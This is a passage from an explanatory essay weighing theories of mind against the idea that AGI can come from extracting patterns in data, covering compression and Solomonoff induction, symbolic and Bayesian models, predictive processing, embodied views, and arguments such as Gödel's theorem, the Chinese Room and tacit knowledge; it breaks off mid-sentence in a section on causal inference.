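A successful network can support two different conclusions. In the view Pinker and Prince call implementational connectionism, networks run the mind's rules much as circuits run a program. In eliminative connectionism, there are no such rules, except as rough descriptions of what the network does. Rumelhart and McClelland leaned towards the eliminative version, which gives more support to the pattern-extraction view.

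### Learning as compression

The mathematical form of the pattern-extraction view equates learning with compression. Someone who can predict a text can store it in fewer bits, because they need to record only what their predictions don't determine.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical predictors. The sender takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the piece that belongs to the actual next symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the symbol after it, and carries on to the end of the text. If the actual symbols had predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the final piece has width $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. Each binary digit in a message halves the interval it could refer to, so pointing to a piece of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ digits. The length of the whole message is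 therefore about

$$-\log_2 (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_t .$$

A symbol predicted with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The receiver runs the same predictor, so it can undo every division and recover the text exactly.

This is the same quantity as the prediction error $L$ that engineers reduce when they train a language model, except that $L$ uses natural logarithms, so dividing $L$ by $\ln 2$ gives the average number of bits per token. A language model with a lower error on a text can compress that text further, ignoring the space needed to store the model.

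Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor in 1964. It considers every program that a universal computer $U$ could run, keeps those whose output begins with the data $x$ seen so far, and trusts short programs more than long ones:

$$M(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|q|},$$

where $|q|$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, since it halves the chance of producing that program by tossing coins. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then $M(xa)/M(x)$.

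The case for Solomonoff's predictor rests on a theorem. Suppose the data come from a process whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and the shortest program for calculating them is $K$ bits long. That process has a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$ in the mixture, so the predictor needs at most about $K$ more bits to encode the whole sequence, however long, than one that knew the process from the start. This result implies that a learner that assumes almost nothing would eventually predict any computable world about as well as anyone could.

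However, no computer can carry out the calculation. To find $M(x)$, it would have to determine which programs eventually print $x$, and some programs run forever without doing so. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can identify all of these. A computer can keep adding the contributions of programs that have printed $x$ so far, but it cannot determine how much of the sum is still missing.

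A short proof shows that no program can learn every sequence that a program can generate. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can run that predictor at each step and print the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence follows a definite and fairly simple pattern, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. Solomonoff's predictor would learn the sequence, so it cannot be a program.

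Any computable learner misses some learnable patterns, and its initial assumptions determine which ones. This affects what "general-purpose" can mean in the pattern-extraction view. If brains are computable, they have such assumptions too, and a theory of human learning has to describe them, which compression alone doesn't do.

Compression also gives every bit equal weight. In a video of a street, the exact texture of the leaves may take up far more bits than the fact that a car is about to hit someone, so a compressor can improve greatly without learning anything that matters to a pedestrian. A compressor also doesn't have to act. Marcus Hutter dealt with this by defining intelligence as the maximisation of some utility function, as Chen notes. His ideal agent uses Solomonoff's weighting to predict the results of its possible actions, then chooses the best one. Like the predictor inside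 it, the agent is not computable, and someone still has to supply the utilities.

### Symbols and rules

Newell and Simon generalised from programs like the Logic Theorist in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into larger expressions, and can create, copy, change and erase these expressions. An expression can refer to something in the world or be an instruction for the machine to follow. They hypothesised that all such systems, and only such systems, have everything general intelligence requires.

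Newell and Simon's evidence included records of people thinking aloud. In one puzzle, the solver must replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 has carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9. Newell and Simon wrote programs that solved such puzzles by similar steps, including some of the same false starts. The solver here needs a way to store "E is 9" and combine it with later findings, but doesn't need a large collection of solved puzzles.

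The hypothesis has trouble accounting for perception and common sense, which is partly why Simon's forecasts failed. It also does not explain how a mind acquires its symbols or how they come to refer to anything.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a different argument for symbols. They started from what they called systematicity, the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A traveller can memorise any phrase in a phrase book without knowing the others. If thoughts were like entries in a phrase book, there should be people who can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.

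Fodor and Pylyshyn explained why a mind that can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John: the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions. A mind that can represent John, the girl and loving, and can put two names around a verb, can form both. They doubted that this systematicity was special to language. An animal without it might learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but be unable to learn the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animal minds are not often like this, though they allowed for exceptions where a particular shape, such as a predator's, matters to a species.

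A connectionist might represent a thought as a set of active features, such as John-as-lover, loving and Mary-as-loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails when two thoughts are combined. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same features for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, loving and hating. Adding a separate feature for every combination would distinguish the two, but would require about as many features as there are sentences. Giving the features an internal grammar would also work, but would reintroduce symbols into the network.

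Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, since a network can implement any computer. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of the mind's architecture, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

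How systematically people think is partly an empirical question. *Systematicity* presents psychological data that strongly support the view that people can generalise from structure alone. In simulations, two widely used kinds of network generalised less than the human subjects did, but tensor networks, whose design supports the processing of relations, did not fall short in this way. This suggests that architecture mattered, at least for networks of that period.

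*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) provided much stronger evidence for the connectionist side. The study used a standard network but changed its training, with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. The network practises on a long series of small invented languages. In each, it sees a few instructions with their results and must carry out a new instruction made from the same words. Word meanings change from one language to the next, so the network cannot rely on memorised meanings and must work them out from the examples and combine them. Baroni's summary for the Catalan research institution ICREA, *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, gives an everyday equivalent, in which a network that knows "twice" encounters the new verb "to tiktok" and immediately understands "to tiktok twice".

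Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same tasks. In one, participants learned instructions from a few examples, and in another they had to guess without any. Of the seven models Lake and Baroni considered, only their network was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Purely symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, who make errors that follow certain habits. Ordinarily trained networks were flexible but unsystematic.

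The experiment refutes the claim that a network must have symbols built in to generalise systematically. It does less to undermine Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanatory argument. They wanted to know why every thinker is systematic, and a network of this type becomes systematic only if its training requires it. Lake and Baroni designed thousands of exercises to train that skill. A child would need some equivalent, either from everyday language or from evolution, and the experiment doesn't identify it. The trained network may also have something like a symbol system in its connections. McLaughlin's dilemma would then still apply, although the symbols would be learned.

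### Bayesian models and the number game

Bayesian psychologists compare a learner to a scientist who has several theories and a little evidence. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses $h$, each with a prior probability $P(h)$, and after seeing examples $X$ revises them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(X \mid h)\, P(h).$$

Joshua Tenenbaum's number game, from his 1999 doctoral thesis, shows how much such a learner can infer from a few examples. The player sees some numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a computer's secret rule and judges which others also fit. After seeing only the number 16, people are unsure and think many numbers might fit. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, most are confident that the rule is "powers of two", though "even numbers" also fits all four.

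Tenenbaum's explanation is that four random even numbers would be unlikely to be all powers of two. If the computer picks its examples at random from the numbers that a hypothesis allows, each example has a probability of one over the size of the hypothesis. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). The evidence therefore favours the powers of two by

$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1.$$

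After the first example the ratio was only about 8 to 1, which is why people hesitate at that point. Even if a player first thought "even numbers" was ten times as likely, the odds against it after four examples would still be about 480 to 1.

The same arithmetic favours strange rules if the player considers more hypotheses. "Powers of two except 32" contains five numbers, so it predicts the examples better than "powers of two" does, by $(6/5)^4$, or about 2 to 1. A rule that accepts only 2, 8, 16 and 64 beats "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. Nobody guesses these rules, because they seem far-fetched, which the model represents as very low priors. Only these priors eliminate the strange rules, although the data were enough to eliminate "even numbers".

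The model's success depends heavily on where its hypotheses and priors come from. In the number game, Tenenbaum supplied them. His list of hypotheses contained mathematical properties, such as odd numbers, squares and multiples of ten, as well as ranges of neighbouring numbers. Modelling a player who had never heard of powers would require different hypotheses.

Bayesians have several answers. Evolution may have supplied some hypotheses, which experiments on infants can test. Learners may also acquire priors from experience by learning at two levels at once. A child who finds that balls, cups and spoons are each named for their shape can guess that the next new noun will refer to a shape too. A learner could also generate hypotheses by combining a few basic concepts and treat longer combinations as less probable. "Powers of two except 32" would then be less probable than "powers of two" because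 it takes longer to express. This applies Solomonoff's weighting to a much smaller language, and someone still has to decide which concepts are basic.

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that many Bayesian models are too easy to fit, because a modeller can adjust the priors after seeing what people did. Another problem is that no brain could check every hypothesis when there are many, so people can at best approximate Bayes' rule. Many Bayesians accept this and present their models as descriptions of the problem people solve (Marr's computational level). They leave open the procedure people use to solve it, which could be a neural network.

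On this account, people can learn much from very little data because they already have so much prior knowledge. The pattern-extraction view is wrong about where human intelligence comes from if evolution supplied most of that knowledge, but it could still be right if people extracted the knowledge from years of earlier experience, because they would then have processed large amounts of data before seeing the four examples.

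### Predictive processing

Supporters of predictive processing, among them the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, hold that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. In this theory, higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones, which send back only the errors. The higher areas then revise their picture of the world until the errors are small. Chen traces Friston's version to earlier proposals that the brain is a Bayesian perceptual system.

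The brain also has to judge how far to trust an error. Suppose it expects a cup to be 100 cm away and the eyes indicate 110 cm. If the visual signal is four times as precise as the expectation, the best estimate is

$$\frac{1 \times 100 + 4 \times 110}{5} = 108 \text{ cm}.$$

In fog the signal would be less precise, and the estimate would stay closer to 100.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the theory some of its best support in 1999, when they trained a network of this type on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its error units responded to a short line but almost stopped responding when the line became longer, as certain cells in the visual cortex do. Rao and Ballard had not built this behaviour into the network. It arose because long edges are common in nature, so the higher level predicts a long line more accurately than one that stops early, which leaves less error.

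Friston's mathematics brings in action. His "surprise" at a sensation $s$ is $-\ln p(s)$, which is the compression cost from earlier in different units. A brain can't calculate it directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the sensation. It can calculate a quantity called free energy:

$$F = D\big[q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid s)\big] - \ln p(s),$$

where $z$ stands for the hidden causes, $q(z)$ is the brain's current guess about them, and $D$ measures how far this guess is from the ideal Bayesian answer. Since $D$ is never negative, $F$ is never lower than the surprise.

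The brain can reduce $F$ in two ways. It can improve the guess $q$, which makes $D$ smaller, and this is perception. It can also act to get a different sensation, which is the only way to reduce $-\ln p(s)$ in the short run, because the guess has no effect on that term. On Friston's account, the brain picks up a cup by predicting the feeling of an arm that has already reached it. The arm isn't there yet, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes remove the error by moving the arm.

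An obvious objection is that an animal could avoid nearly all surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room. Friston and Clark reply that animals have built-in expectations of being warm, fed and active, so a hungry animal in a dark room would soon be very surprised. The reply works, but it extends "expectation" to what most people would call a need or a goal. If a theorist can explain any behaviour by assuming the animal has a suitable expectation, the theory rules out little until someone measures those expectations independently. Chen makes the related criticism that definitions of intelligence as predictive ability don't adequately explain how predictions connect with behaviour and benefits.

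Predictive processing resembles the way engineers train language models more closely than the other brain theories do, since both rely on reducing prediction error. But a language model in its first stage of training receives text that others have chosen, whereas an animal's movements determine much of what it senses next. The animal can therefore test its predictions, and its expectations give it a reason to care about some of them more than others.

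### Embodied and dynamical views

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism's body and activity help determine what there is for it to perceive, and that cognition is this continuing activity. They called this view enactive, and rejected the idea that the mind takes in data and builds an internal copy of a world that exists independently of it.

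They drew on an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and its movements carried the other in a basket through a mechanical link, so both saw much the same stripes. Afterwards, the walking kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither until they had moved freely for a couple of days.

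The two groups of kittens saw nearly the same things but learned different amounts, which is strong evidence against a theory that only the quantity of visual data matters. A defender of pattern extraction could answer that the walking kittens had better data, because they could relate what they saw to their own movements. This answer seems fair, and the experiment doesn't rule out that learning such relations is computation. But the data a learner needs may then include the results of its own actions.

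The philosopher Tim van Gelder attacked the computational view itself in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He asked how an engineer could keep a steam engine at constant speed. A computational solution would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction to the steam valve, make the correction and start again. James Watt's governor of the late eighteenth century has no such steps. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve. As it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. The angle $\theta$ of the arms follows

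$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, $n$ the gearing, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ friction. The engine's speed depends in turn on $\theta$. Each continuously affects the other, and van Gelder argued that it would be a mistake to call the angle a representation of the speed. He proposed that cognition might be more like the governor than like the calculating device, with brain, body and surroundings influencing one another all the time.

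The idea fits walking, reaching and catching well, but it is much less convincing for thinking about things that are absent. A person planning next year's holiday, or wondering what would have happened if a train had been late, can't rely on continuous contact with the thing they are thinking about, so they seem to need something that stands in for it. William Bechtel also disputed the governor example, arguing that the arms do represent the engine's speed, because the governor works only if their angle carries that information to the valve.

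Even if van Gelder is right about the mind, a digital computer can solve the governor's equation to any desired accuracy. A simulated governor can control a real engine only if someone connects it to the valve, but that is an engineering task. The same applies to Hubert Dreyfus's argument, which Chen cites, that AI can't have genuine intelligence because intelligence requires a body. Chen responds by considering AI agents with senses and movement. So neither view shows that a machine couldn't match human performance. A separate argument is that some mental processes can't be modelled mathematically at all.

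### Which theories contradict which claim

Only two of these theories, the dynamical and the enactive, contradict the computational view, and how sharply they do so depends on the definition of computation. Van Gelder took it to mean a sequence of discrete steps that operate on representations. A broader definition that includes analogue devices might cover the governor too, in which case he and the computationalists would disagree only about what kind of computation thinking is. Varela, Thompson and Rosch would still object, since they reject the idea that the mind processes information about a ready-made world. Both theories also contradict the pattern-extraction view, which depends on the computational one.

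The symbolic theories contradict only the pattern-extraction view. Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn all thought that the mind computes, but they explained intelligence by structured expressions and the operations on them. A learner can't get these from any amount of data unless it can already form such expressions or can develop the ability to. Lake and Baroni's network is evidence that training can produce this ability, at least in a small domain. Pinker and Prince accepted pattern learning as part of how people remember irregular past tenses, but rejected it as an explanation of regular ones.

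Bayesian models are compatible with the computational view. They conflict with the pattern-extraction view to the extent that their priors are innate or specific to one kind of problem. Predictive processing conflicts with the pattern-extraction view only where it relies on built-in expectations, such as the expectation of being fed. Connectionism and the compression theory are the main supports for the pattern-extraction view, but neither establishes it, because a connectionist network can start with any amount of built-in structure, and Solomonoff's mathematics describes an ideal learner that no brain could be.

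## Arguments that machines processing data cannot match the mind

Even if van Gelder was right about the governor, his example did not settle whether a computer could do what people do. Other philosophers and mathematicians have tried to settle it with arguments that would hold however much data and computing power a machine had. Such an argument affects a forecast of AGI only if it implies that machines will fail to do something. A proof that machines understand nothing would not change the forecast date if they could still do the work.

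### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic shows the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The argument concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically to derive theorems.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence $G$ that in effect states "$F$ does not prove $G$". If $F$ proved $G$, it would also prove that a proof of $G$ exists, which contradicts $G$. So if $F$ is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradictions, it does not prove $G$. Since this is what $G$ states, $G$ is true.

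Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sets out the argument that Lucas and Penrose built on this, roughly as follows:

1. For any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, people can come to know that its Gödel sentence is true.
2. A formal system can come to know something only by proving it, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. So people can know something that the system cannot, whichever system it is, and no such system is identical to a human mind.

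The doubtful premise is that people can always know that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove this conditional too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that people have an advantage only if they know that $F$ is consistent. They have good grounds for thinking that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But a program that reproduced everything a mathematician can do might have billions of parts, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it would ever contradict itself. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that its axioms led to a contradiction.

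The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose replied that they can correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they can in principle see to be true. His argument is therefore about an idealised mathematician, whereas AGI has to match real ones.

Lucas and Penrose predict a limit on machines' performance, since every machine would miss some truth that a person could establish. This limit is narrow, because a second machine with one more axiom could prove the first machine's Gödel sentence, and no job requires a machine to prove its own. Jonathan Simon adds that even if the argument succeeded, people might deal with the world around them using only abilities that a computer could have.

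### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith's objection to AGI, that mathematics cannot model the necessary systems, is broader. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the examples of such complex systems include turbulence, the brain and human conversation. A very simple equation shows part of the difficulty:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n).$$

If $x_0$ is a number between 0 and 1, a small error in measuring it doubles, on average, at every step. Someone who knows $x_0$ to ten decimal places can predict the sequence for about 33 steps, and ten more decimal places add only about 33 more. Landgrebe and Smith consider complex systems even harder to predict, because what such a system does next can depend on its whole history, and averaging over its past behaviour loses information needed for forecasting.

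They have two arguments, in Jonathan Simon's reconstruction. One is about how people cope with their surroundings:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems, where an adequate model is one whose predictions are reliable enough for the purpose at hand.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by adequately modelling some of them.
4. So brains are not computers.

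Jonathan Simon replies that "cope" has two meanings. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models would, people don't cope, since storms and market crashes regularly surprise them. If it means something less demanding, such as getting by, a computer could cope too, using rough models that are often wrong.

Landgrebe and Smith's other argument is that the brain is a complex system, so no computer can model it closely enough to emulate it, and they conclude that the brain isn't a computer. Jonathan Simon answers that emulating one particular brain is different from emulating a brain of the human type. Nobody can predict the hundredth value of the equation above from a rough measurement of the first, but any laptop can produce a sequence that varies in much the same way. Similarly, a program might have a mind of the human kind without being able to predict what any actual person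 will say. Even if engineers could never copy a particular brain exactly, it would not follow that the brain doesn't compute.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, questions whether AGI requires a copy of the brain. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine gets the same results by any method, from emulation, in which it also follows the same procedure in detail. He thinks AGI needs only simulation good enough to fall within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard that human drivers don't meet. Rapaport would count serious accidents instead. He also thinks that every useful model leaves things out, because an agent that attended to everything could never act.

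Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it. Turing proved that no program can identify every program that runs forever, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They argue that known mathematics cannot model complex systems, then cite physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

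Some of the failures Landgrebe and Smith predicted are specific enough to check. They held that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. They expected machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already gave appropriate responses. Chatbots still make mistakes in conversation, but they have done far better than the argument allowed. This suggests that a machine can use language without an exact mathematical theory of it.

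### The Chinese Room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes of the characters in the book, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker. Searle has done what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He later put the argument in this form:

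1. A program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning, which are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room. A single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either, but a whole brain can, and the whole system of man, rules and written records might too. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outside the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics then questioned whether he would know, because if he were running a second mind in his head, it might understand things that he did not.

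Much of the story's force also comes from its small scale. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, performs roughly 350 billion operations per token. A man doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce each token. People's sense of what a man with a book could understand may be a poor guide to a system of that size, though this doesn't show that the system would understand anything.

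The main disagreement is over whether manipulating symbols can be enough for meaning. Functionalists think it can, if the symbols play the right part in connecting a system's inputs, its existing internal states and what it does next. Searle thought the biology of the brain mattered as well. He accepted the idea of a thinking machine, and Rapaport quotes him as calling "our bodies with our brains" machines.

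Searle's Chinese Room argument does not limit how well a machine can perform, because it assumes that the answers are perfect. People who accept his conclusion and people who reject it should therefore expect the same test results from a machine.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument that did imply limits on performance. They defined meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker is trying to achieve. They argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because its training data contains only the words.

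Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages the small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller expected it to fail. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers.

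Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, partly because they were trained on far more than small talk, including many descriptions of people using sticks against bears. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the history of physics is also relevant. Physicists have inferred hidden processes from limited observations, and *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) suggests that a machine with suitable initial assumptions might also learn to predict physical processes.

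Bender can still say a chatbot that gives good advice about bears doesn't know what a bear is. But if no answer from the chatbot could count as evidence against her claim, the claim has become like Searle's and no longer affects forecasts of what machines will do.

### The claim that machines already have general intelligence

If intelligence depends on what a system does, as functionalists hold, then we should look for it in behaviour. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, applies this reasoning to language models and concludes that AGI is already here. People credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the commentary argues that fairness requires the same standard for machines. It holds that language models meet this standard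 because they now perform well across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and his co-authors used. The lowest includes ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make. Chen and his co-authors argued that leading models meet the lower two levels, which is already more than anyone asks of an individual person.

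They also rejected several supposed requirements for intelligence. They argued that a body isn't necessary, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They said initiative isn't necessary either, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. They accepted that models need far more data than children do, but argued that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year.

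On the philosophy website Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that giving good answers isn't enough to make a machine intelligent. An enormous look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. It would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms (about $10^{80}$), since 26 letters and a space allow $27^{1000}$, or about $10^{1431}$, possible conversations of 1,000 characters. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example shows that intelligence and good output are different things.

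He is right about the definition, but the size does affect the evidence. A machine that fits into a building cannot store a reply to every conversation, so it must work out most of its replies some other way, and that way might count as intelligence. Maudlin thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which the commentary disputes.

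Maudlin's better point is that appearance is weaker evidence where convincing imitations are common. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a town where many people make wax fruit. In the same way, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence of thought when engineers built a system to produce human-sounding text. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that companies reason in a circle: they train models to pass for thoughtful, then take the resemblance as proof of thought. This argument weakens the evidence from Turing tests more than the evidence from programming because, as Salvaggio accepts, code either runs or it doesn't.

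In *AI and the human mind*, a reply printed in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that people and language models are not equally mysterious. Engineers know that a language model works by predicting tokens, and he thinks this mechanism explains its behaviour without any need to suppose intelligence. But engineers can know what training rewards without knowing how the trained network solves a problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. By Vannacci's standard, if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by signals between cells, he would also seem to have no reason to call people intelligent.

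All three of these critics could accept that machines could do everything people do. Other objections, to the commentary's definition of general intelligence, matter more to forecasters. The commentary first describes general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous page, pointed out that it later says machines need not do tasks that involve moving a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable.

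Will Conner, another commenter there, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly. This is a claim about performance. A system that only answers questions can't run a company, however good its answers are, so someone who expected AGI to run companies would not think it had arrived. We would need experiments, not a comparison with an oracle, to find out whether a language model connected to tools can acquire this ability.

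### Skills that nobody can put into words

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s, when programmers had to write out the rules their programs followed. He argued that computers can't have many human skills, because a computer can act only on explicit instructions and these skills consist of practical know-how that nobody can turn into instructions. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus concluded that computers could never drive cars.

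That was a clear prediction about performance, and it was wrong. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, has carried members of the public in cars without a human driver since 2020. This shows that a machine can drive in traffic, but not that it can drive anywhere a person can, because the cars operate in areas that Waymo has chosen and mapped, and can request guidance from human staff.

Dreyfus wrongly assumed that someone must spell out a skill before a computer can perform it. A learning system needs only examples and some measure of error. Nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face, for instance, but engineers can show a network millions of labelled faces and let training adjust the parameters. The computer still follows explicit instructions for arithmetic, but none of them is a rule about faces.

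Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks don't need stated rules, but he argued that they would not generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and had something like a human body. This view is close to the embodied theories. Lowney explains that the sociologist Harry Collins instead placed the limit at knowledge that belongs to a community. For example, a newcomer to a city has to pick up how closely people stand in a queue or when drivers expect others to give way, and these habits can change without anyone announcing it.

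The computer scientist Peter Denning has revived the argument for the period of language models. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, his publisher's announcement, traces the error to Turing's assumption in 1950 that intelligence can exist without a body. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, develops the case at book length, and SciTechDaily quotes its main steps, which amount to this:

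1. A computer can process only what someone or something has encoded in a physical form that it can recognise.
2. Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully express, resists such encoding.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. So computers are unlikely to reach human-level intelligence.

For Denning, tacit knowledge includes common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, practical skills, and a society's cultural and historical background. His main example of failure is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but Denning judges that these still didn't give a program enough common sense to be an expert.

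Cyc is good evidence that people can't write down everything they know, but it is poor evidence about systems that learn. Those systems can learn from recordings, which can carry the effects of knowledge that nobody has described. Denning observes that a violinist can't explain to a beginner how to play beautifully, but a recording of the violinist contains the timing and tone, and a machine can learn to reproduce them. Denning also argues that scientists can't transfer tacit knowledge to machines because they don't know how it works in people. But people can use a process without understanding it, as farmers did when they bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Denning allows that neural networks may develop tacit knowledge of their own, though how much they could do with it remains an open question.

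Denning makes two claims about the limits of machines. He says that a robot could never know how a musician feels while playing, which denies it an experience but does not limit what an audience would hear. He also predicts that larger language models will not produce thought indistinguishable from human thought, the aim of Turing's test. The GPT-4.5 result is evidence against this prediction, but it is not decisive because those conversations lasted only five minutes. Someone who worked with a machine for several months might be better able to expose it, since more would depend on shared history and on what people leave unsaid. If Denning is right about context, machines should continue to fail in these longer interactions.

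### What observation alone cannot settle

A recording of a skill may be enough for a machine to imitate it, but a machine that decides what to do needs to know what its actions will cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives examples. Seeing covers what a symptom indicates about a disease, doing covers whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

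Suppose someone watches a switch and a lamp for a year without touching either. Let $X$ be 1 when the switch is on and $Y$ be 1 when the lamp is lit. $X$ and $Y$ are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. At least two models of the world would produce these observations.

| | Switch controls lamp | Hidden timer controls both |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the switch | $X$ is 0 or 1 at random | $X$ copies a timer $U$, which is 0 or 1 at random |
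| What sets the lamp | $Y$ copies $X$ | $Y$ copies $U$ |
| How often both are on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often both are off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the lamp is lit after someone sets the switch to on | 1 | 1/2 |

Pearl writes $do(X=1)$ for setting the switch by hand, as opposed to finding it on. This replaces whatever normally determines $X$ and leaves everything else alone. In the model with the timer, the lamp goes on following the timer, so

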